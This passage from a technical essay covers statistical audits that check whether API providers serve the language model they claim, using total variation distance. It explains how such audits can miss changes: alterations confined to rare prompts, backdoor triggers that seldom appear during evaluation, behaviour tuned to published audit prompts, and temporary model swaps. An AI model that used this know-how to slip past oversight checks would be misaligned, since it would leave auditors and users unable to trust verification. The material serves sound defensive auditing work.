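Sampling noise inflates these figures, so they cannot yet be read as distances between models. The first row shows the effect. A model's true distance from itself is 0, but two samples of 15 answers differ by chance, and every chance difference raises J. For a fair coin, two sets of 15 flips have an average TV of about 0.14. The bias is larger for questions with a larger number of common answers, so subtracting 0.140 from the other rows would not correct it reliably. The second row is evidence of a real difference between providers, but it does not establish that their TV is 0.23.

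Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that served the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result, because 95% of pairs of different models are further apart than that 5% threshold. At least 7% of the comparisons between halves of one model's answers also exceed the threshold, so chance alone could account for two or three of the ten. The most divergent pair, two hosts of a small Llama model, is well beyond the threshold. Bruckner notes that updated weights, quantization or caching could explain such gaps without any intent to deceive.

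The same questions could support a proper distance test if the auditor collected more answers to each. With a local copy of the reference, the auditor can compute the probability of each short answer, and needs samples only to estimate the endpoint's probabilities. If a question has K equally likely answers and the endpoint matches the reference, the true TV distance is zero, but the observed TV after n answers averages about 0.4·√((K − 1)/n). Reducing this bias to 0.05 takes about 64 answers for a coin flip, 600 for ten possible answers and 6,300 for a hundred. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error but not the bias.

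At the average price in Bruckner's survey, 600 answers to each of the 40 questions would cost about $2.50. Honest engines differed by a single-token TV of about 0.02 on the robot story, well below the accept threshold of 0.1, so an honest provider should be able to pass. The test would measure TV for these 40 questions only.

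## What an accepted model can still do differently

If an audited model is at TV distance d from the reference, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most d between the two. If f(x) is the score of output x, P is the reference and Q is the audited model, the difference between the average scores is Σ f(x)(Q(x) − P(x)). This sum is largest when f is 1 on every output that is more likely under Q than under P and 0 on the rest, and it then equals the TV distance. One reason Price and colleagues give for measuring TV is that it limits the change in any fixed evaluation metric.

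Acceptance in the running example is evidence only that the TV distance is below 0.2 (l1 below 0.4), so an accepted model could still score almost 20 percentage points lower than the reference on a pass-or-fail benchmark. The largest possible change in an average grows in proportion to the range of the quantity measured. If outputs can be up to 1,000 tokens long, for example, the average length could change by almost 200 tokens.

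The limit holds only for the prompts, output length and sampling settings used in the test. A test on 500-token outputs also covers the first 100 tokens, because cutting outputs short cannot increase the distance. It doesn't cover tokens after the 500th. The distance between vLLM and SGLang, for example, varied with both prompt and output length.

### Prompts that carry little weight

When the auditor draws prompts from a fixed distribution, the overall TV distance is the average of the per-prompt distances, weighted by prompt probability. The MMD test of Gao and colleagues averages over prompts in the same way.

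Markov's inequality implies that at most half of the prompts, by weight, can have a distance of twice the average or more. For example, if the average TV distance is 0.1, up to half of the prompts by weight could have a TV distance of 0.2.

If a change affects only prompts with total weight a, it can raise the average TV by at most a, however drastic it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. If a provider changed only its answers to these messages, the average TV would be at most 0.0009, even if every answer changed. That is less than a hundredth of the running example's accept threshold. A random sample of 738 messages would have only a 31% chance of including any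 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The same document reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. Automated graders found that 27% of answers from the previous version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 92% from the new one. The TV on those conversations was therefore at least about 0.65 (l1 1.3). If such prompts have a weight of 0.01%, a difference of that size adds less than 0.0001 to the overall TV.

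OpenAI runs separate tests on difficult cases because such conversations are rare. An auditor can do the same by testing each important group of prompts against its own thresholds. If the auditor can read both models' probabilities, testing one group takes about 600 outputs. Testing ten groups takes about 10,600 in total if the auditor divides the 5% error probability equally among them.

Separate tests help only with groups the auditor thought of. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase or feature of the prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies triggers that almost never occur during an evaluation but occur reliably in use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an auditor needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the TV distance between the users' and the auditor's prompt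 distributions is t, the average distance that users experience can exceed the auditor's figure by up to t.

Ordinary bugs can also depend on rare conditions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code that began on March 26, 2026. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An auditor who sent only fresh prompts would have measured no effect. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause.

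Changes to a model's weights are harder to confine to one kind of prompt. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and then tested it on Wikipedia text. Their test detected the change more than half the time after just one pass through the examples. An audit on a few kinds of prompt may therefore catch a retrained or compressed model but miss a fault in the surrounding software or a planted trigger.

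### Prompts the provider has already seen

Averaging over prompts also assumes that the provider could not prepare for them. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers to a test set that its developer may have seen. Two models can answer identically on the test set and differently on everything else, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart.

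Talwar proves that evaluation under these conditions works only if a small number of inputs carry nearly all of the weight. Words come close to this, since the 10,000 most common words make up nearly 93% of all the words in a large collection of Reddit posts. The theorems concern scores such as accuracy, but the argument also applies to distance. If a published list of audit prompts accounts for 93% of actual use, the remaining 7% can raise the average TV distance by as much as 0.07 without affecting the audit.

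An auditor can solve this problem by drawing new prompts for every audit and making them look like ordinary traffic. Estimating an average score to within α then takes on the order of 1/α² prompts, whatever distribution they come from. If the developer may have seen the prompts, and k of them carry nearly all the weight, Talwar's bound on the number needed is roughly k/α².

### Harmful outputs that used to be rare

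TV measures how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes. Suppose the reference gives dangerous instructions in one answer in a million. At TV 0.1, an audited model could give them in about one answer in ten. Another model at the same TV could differ only in using a harmless phrase in 60% of answers instead of 50%. The test in the running example should accept both models.

A limit on probability ratios distinguishes the two cases. If no output may be more than twice as likely under the audited model as under the reference, the probability of the dangerous instructions can rise to at most two in a million, while that of the harmless phrase can still rise to 60%.

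Such a limit is expensive to verify. The auditor has to read both models' probabilities, and a finite sample always leaves room for exceptions. Suppose the auditor draws N outputs from the audited model and none breaks the limit. With 95% confidence, outputs that break it have a total probability below about 3/N. For any event, the audited model's probability is then at most

2 × (the reference's probability) + 3/N

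With 3,000 outputs, this limits the dangerous instructions to about 0.1% of answers. That is far below the 20% that acceptance allows in the running example, but still a thousand times the reference's rate. Lowering the limit to a few in a million would take about three million outputs.

Honest providers would also fail the test, because top-20 truncation gave 29% of the sequences an infinite ratio in the comparison of vLLM and SGLang.

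An auditor can test for the harmful event directly, using only the model's text and a way to recognise the harm. If none of 299 answers is harmful, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 harmless answers, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

An automated judge's mistakes matter more as the event becomes rarer. If 0.01% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about ten in eleven flagged answers are false alarms. People can review the flagged answers, but they also disagree with one another. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

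*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calls plain repeated sampling computationally infeasible at scale for rare harms. Its method uses fewer samples to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query, then applies extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large values) to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries.

Importance sampling is a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The auditor draws outputs from an altered model that produces the harm often, then weights each output by the ratio of its probability under the audited model to its probability under the altered one. This can reduce the number of samples needed from millions to thousands, but it requires the audited model's probabilities. It also underestimates the risk if the audited model causes harm through outputs that the altered model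 rarely produces.

### Harms that nobody listed

The main argument for bounding TV distance is that it limits how much more likely any harmful output can be than under the reference, even if the auditor never thought of that harm. Testing directly for specific harms, even a thousand of them, doesn't limit the others.

Another change that Anthropic describes shows why this coverage matters. On April 16, 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the length of responses. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions on the evaluations the company ran. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A limit on TV applies to every evaluation that uses the tested prompts and settings, whether or not a company chooses to run it.

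But an accept threshold of TV 0.1 still allows a drop of 10 percentage points, and Anthropic thought a 3% drop was enough to reverse the change. A TV test therefore limits many kinds of harm loosely, whereas a direct test can set a strict limit on one known harm.

The two tests can use the same outputs. If an auditor draws 600 outputs to estimate the TV distance and a reliable judge finds none of them harmful, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs on those prompts is below 0.5%.

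### Many answers from the same model

A small distance on one answer can become a large distance over many. Suppose a user collects m independent answers, and each has the same TV from the reference. By the coupling described in the first section, each answer can be paired with a reference answer so that the two agree with probability 1 − TV. All m pairs then agree with probability (1 − TV)^m, so the distance between the two whole collections is at most

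1 − (1 − TV)^m

If a model is at a TV distance of 0.02 from the reference, the TV distance between collections of 100 independent answers from each is at most 0.87 (l1 1.73). It reaches this limit when the model's extra probability is all on answers that the reference never gives. For example, a model that invents a drug dose in 2% of its answers will do so at least once in 100 answers with probability 0.87, even if the reference never does.

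If the difference is a slight shift of probability between common answers, the distance grows much more slowly. The last column of the table shows this for a model that answers "yes" 52% of the time instead of 50%.

| Answers | TV if the reference never gives the new answers | TV if "yes" goes from 50% to 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

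The change in the answers' expected average score does not compound in this way and is still at most 0.02 over 100 answers. A user who cares about average quality can therefore rely on the TV distance for a single answer, but a user who could be harmed by one bad answer has to consider the whole collection.

The formula also assumes that the prompts do not depend on earlier answers. In a long conversation or an agent's task, each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The limit then applies only if the TV is at most 0.02 for every prompt that can arise. One unusual answer may lead to prompts that the auditor never tested.

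At the scale of a public service, even tiny probabilities produce incidents. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They measure the probability that each query produces a given behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. An auditor could make the same forecast for both the reference and the audited model to see whether rare failures have become more likely.

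### How long an acceptance lasts

A test covers only the period in which the auditor drew the samples. If the model changes during that period, the test measures a mixture of the models' output distributions. If the auditor samples evenly over ten days, an endpoint that serves the genuine model for nine days and an unrelated one on the tenth has a TV distance of about 0.1 from the reference, so it could pass.

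Faults can also grow after an audit. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug in the Claude Sonnet 4 incident mentioned earlier began on August 5, 2025, and that its effect increased between August 29 and September 4. An audit in mid-August would have missed the worst week. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents that year in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X because of rogue employees or a faulty update.

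Monitoring gives a rough idea of how often endpoints change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* followed 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes occur at random, a rate of 2.2 per year means a 42% chance of at least one within three months of an audit. Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days with their text-only method. Both methods test for any change, so many of these endpoints may have stayed within an accept threshold of TV 0.1.

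An auditor can use such a monitor to decide when to repeat the full test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a single letter as the prompt and reads the log-probabilities of one output token. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The monitor works only where the interface returns log-probabilities. A one-letter prompt also would not have revealed the bug in idle Claude Code sessions. When the monitor detects a change, the auditor still has to measure the distance again to decide whether the endpoint should pass.
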